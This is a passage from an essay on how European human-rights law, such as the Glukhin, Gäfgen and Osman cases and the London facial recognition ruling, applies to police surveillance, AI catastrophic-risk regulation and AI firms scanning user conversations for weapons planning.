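The European Court of Human Rights gave its first judgment on face recognition, *Case of Glukhin v. Russia*, in July 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had staged a peaceful protest alone on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of another protester. The police used face recognition to identify him from pictures on the messaging service Telegram, and then to find and arrest him on the underground. His offence was failing to notify the authorities of the protest. The judges called the technology "highly intrusive" and found that using it against him was not "necessary in a democratic society". They were unanimous, according to *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*. The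 judgment depended heavily on how trivial the offence was and on the fact that Glukhin was exercising his right to free expression, so it doesn't forbid the police to look for a murderer in the same way.

In February 2024, facial recognition cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson with his brother, who was on bail. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, sued the Metropolitan Police in the latest British challenge. The force rewrote its policy during the case, and on 21 April 2026 the judges, Holgate and Farbey, dismissed the challenge to the new policy.

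The new policy allows police to use live face recognition at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and to find someone whom intelligence places at a particular location. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the police identify crime hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and selecting those with crime rates in the top quarter for the local command area. They also use "operational experience", in the policy's words. The claimants thought that phrase too subjective, but the judges took it to mean the force's accumulated knowledge, not an officer's hunch.

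The claimants argued only the first of the five questions, so the police commissioner claimed too much in calling the ruling proof that the cameras were lawful. The judges did not decide whether the policy was proportionate, declined to speculate about permanent cameras, and heard hardly any argument about race. As Page points out, they also did not need to ask whether the offences on the list were serious enough to make the scanning necessary.

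Police figures in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment* suggest how a court might answer the fifth question. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in a year and gave 12 false alerts (about one per 250,000 faces), none of which led to an arrest. The police also credit the technology with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn’t over* puts the number of faces scanned in a year at 4.2 million. It also reports that the police have paid Thompson a settlement and that he is seeking to appeal. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the government now plans a law with specific powers and a new independent oversight body, so Parliament may change the rules before a court answers the remaining questions.

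### Where judges refuse to weigh

Article 3 of the Convention bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and it lists no public aims that could justify an exception. That ban faced a hard test in 2002, when Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy, Jakob von Metzler, for ransom in Frankfurt. The police caught him, but he wouldn't reveal where the boy was. According to a police note in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany*, the deputy chief of police ordered an officer to threaten him with pain, to be inflicted under medical supervision and without causing injuries. The note says the only purpose was to save the child's life. Gäfgen talked, but unknown to the police, he had already killed the boy.

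In 2010 a majority of the court's Grand Chamber held that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not severe enough to be torture (Human Rights Law Centre, *Threat of Torture during Interrogation Amounts to Inhuman Treatment*). The blog Strasbourg Observers (2020) quotes the court's view that "there can be no weighing of other interests against article 3", even to save a life. The police had a very sympathetic reason for the threat, since they were trying to save a known child, perhaps with only hours left, and the man they threatened had caused the emergency. People who believe in thresholds may answer that one life is too few to reach one, but the court's reasoning would also rule out an exception to save a larger number.

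Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view of the right to life in February 2006, when it struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane. One reason was that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use the military in this way. The other was that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects of an operation to save other people. The judges rejected the argument that the passengers would die soon anyway, because a life is equally protected however short it may be, and because people on the ground often can't be sure what is happening on board. They also found it unrealistic to claim that passengers consent to this risk by boarding. The state may still shoot down a plane that carries only the attackers.

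The ruling is stricter than the doctrine of double effect, which might allow the air force to shoot down the plane. The air force needs to stop the plane but doesn't need the passengers to die, so their deaths look like a side effect. But the ruling doesn't settle how the court would treat a catastrophe. The judges did not decide whether people might have to sacrifice their lives when an attack threatens to destroy the whole legal and political community, because the law in question did not deal with such attacks.

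Few AI products do anything that resembles torture or shooting down a plane, and privacy is a qualified right. The right to liberty falls between the absolute rights and the qualified ones. Under Article 5 of the Convention, a state may detain people only on listed grounds, such as a reasonable suspicion that they have committed an offence, and a general benefit to the public is not one of them. If Robert Dillon had been arrested in Europe on a match that gave no reasonable suspicion, no court would have weighed his night in jail against the value of safety research. A state can suspend some of these protections in a war or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but it can't suspend the ban on torture.

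### The duty to protect life

States must also protect people from dangers that others create. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the Strasbourg court held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of a particular person. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), it extended the duty to dangerous activities. Methane had exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum below, two years after experts warned the authorities. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act on the warning.

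Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a similar duty to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. They interpret the right to life using the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and irreversible harm. Since experts broadly agree that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero, they conclude that states must regulate without waiting for proof.

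The rubbish tip case partly supports Druzin and colleagues, because nobody could have named the victims in advance. But experts had inspected that tip and knew the danger from methane. The Strasbourg court's 2024 ruling against Switzerland over climate change involved a threat closer in scale to an AI catastrophe, but the judges could rely on a wide scientific consensus about the danger. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that no such consensus exists on AI, and that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. If any risk above zero created a duty, states would also have to regulate against many far-fetched disasters.

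A weaker version of their argument is more convincing. A government that hears serious warnings from many experts should at least investigate, require developers to test dangerous models, and prepare to stop one. None of this infringes anyone's right to privacy or liberty. The duty to protect people doesn't let a state use means that are otherwise forbidden. Germany had a duty to protect Jakob von Metzler and people whom a hijacked plane might hit, but in both cases it could use only lawful means.

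### How far these rights bind a company

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints only against states, so nobody can sue an AI company there. Human rights law affects companies indirectly. If a government orders a company to search its users' messages, the government has to justify the search. States must also pass laws that protect people from private companies, and data protection law is the most developed example. The GDPR's legitimate interest test involves most of the same questions as a proportionality test.

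Such laws also have limits. Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022 for collecting facial images of people in the UK, and the company was still disputing in the Court of Appeal that British law applied to it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The United Nations adopted principles in 2011 under which all companies should respect human rights, but they are not a treaty and no court enforces them. A company can still use the five questions to check its own conduct, and it will often have to answer similar ones anyway.

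### Scanning conversations for weapons

AI companies already search what people type. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, a small team reviews the conversation and may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Anthropic's 2025 privacy terms allowed it to keep conversations flagged by its software for up to two years, and the software's scores for up to seven. The purpose is serious, because a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon could contribute to a catastrophe.

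Suppose the example firm does the same with its general model. Users have 100 million conversations a month, and in ten of them someone is seriously trying to build such a weapon. The firm's software finds nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, which comes to

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 false alarms a month.

For each would-be attacker, the firm's reviewers would read the conversations of more than a thousand virologists, novelists, students and worried parents.

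On the first question, the lesson from South Wales Police is that the firm should publish what its software looks for, how long it keeps conversations, who reads them and when it calls the police. A clause that lets the firm review "harmful content" gives its staff the kind of open discretion that the judges rejected in *Bridges*. Preventing mass killing easily satisfies the second question. But once the software exists, a government may ask the firm to search for protesters as well, a risk that Glukhin's case illustrates.

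Scanning has a rational connection to the aim, though a limited one. It can catch people who use the firm's own servers, but not those who download another developer's model and run it at home.

The fourth question would change the firm's plan most. The model can refuse a dangerous request immediately, without anyone keeping the conversation. Refusals won't catch a person who spreads a project over many innocent-looking requests, so the firm has some reason to keep conversations, but probably for weeks rather than years unless the software has flagged them. The firm can also add a second automatic check before any person reads a conversation. If that check removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and misses one of the nine real cases, reviewers will read about 108 conversations a month, eight of them dangerous. It is hard to judge whether missing that one case compromises the aim unacceptably,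 since that case might be the attack that succeeds. The firm could reduce the risk of missing it by sending the most alarming conversations straight to a reviewer.

The remaining question is whether the scanning strikes a fair balance between users' privacy and the public aim. Whichever account of privacy one accepts, software that scans a conversation without keeping it intrudes much less than a stranger who reads it. A court that followed *Bridges* would probably call the effect on each user slight. I think it should also count the people who stop asking about an illness or a political worry because they know somebody may be reading. The scanning seems justified to me if the categories are narrow, storage is short and the second check is in place. Keeping every conversation for years in case it proves useful does not seem justified, nor does training new products on conversations the firm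 kept only to detect weapons.

A government that made such scanning compulsory would face a stricter test than the firm, whose scanning affects only people who chose its product and can stop using it. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a law that required messaging services to store everyone's messages and help the security services decrypt them.

When a reviewer finds a credible plan, the firm should tell the police what the user wrote and why it seems serious, rather than sending only a score. The report may give the police a duty under *Osman* to protect the intended victims. It doesn't by itself entitle them to arrest the user, who may, for example, be writing a novel.
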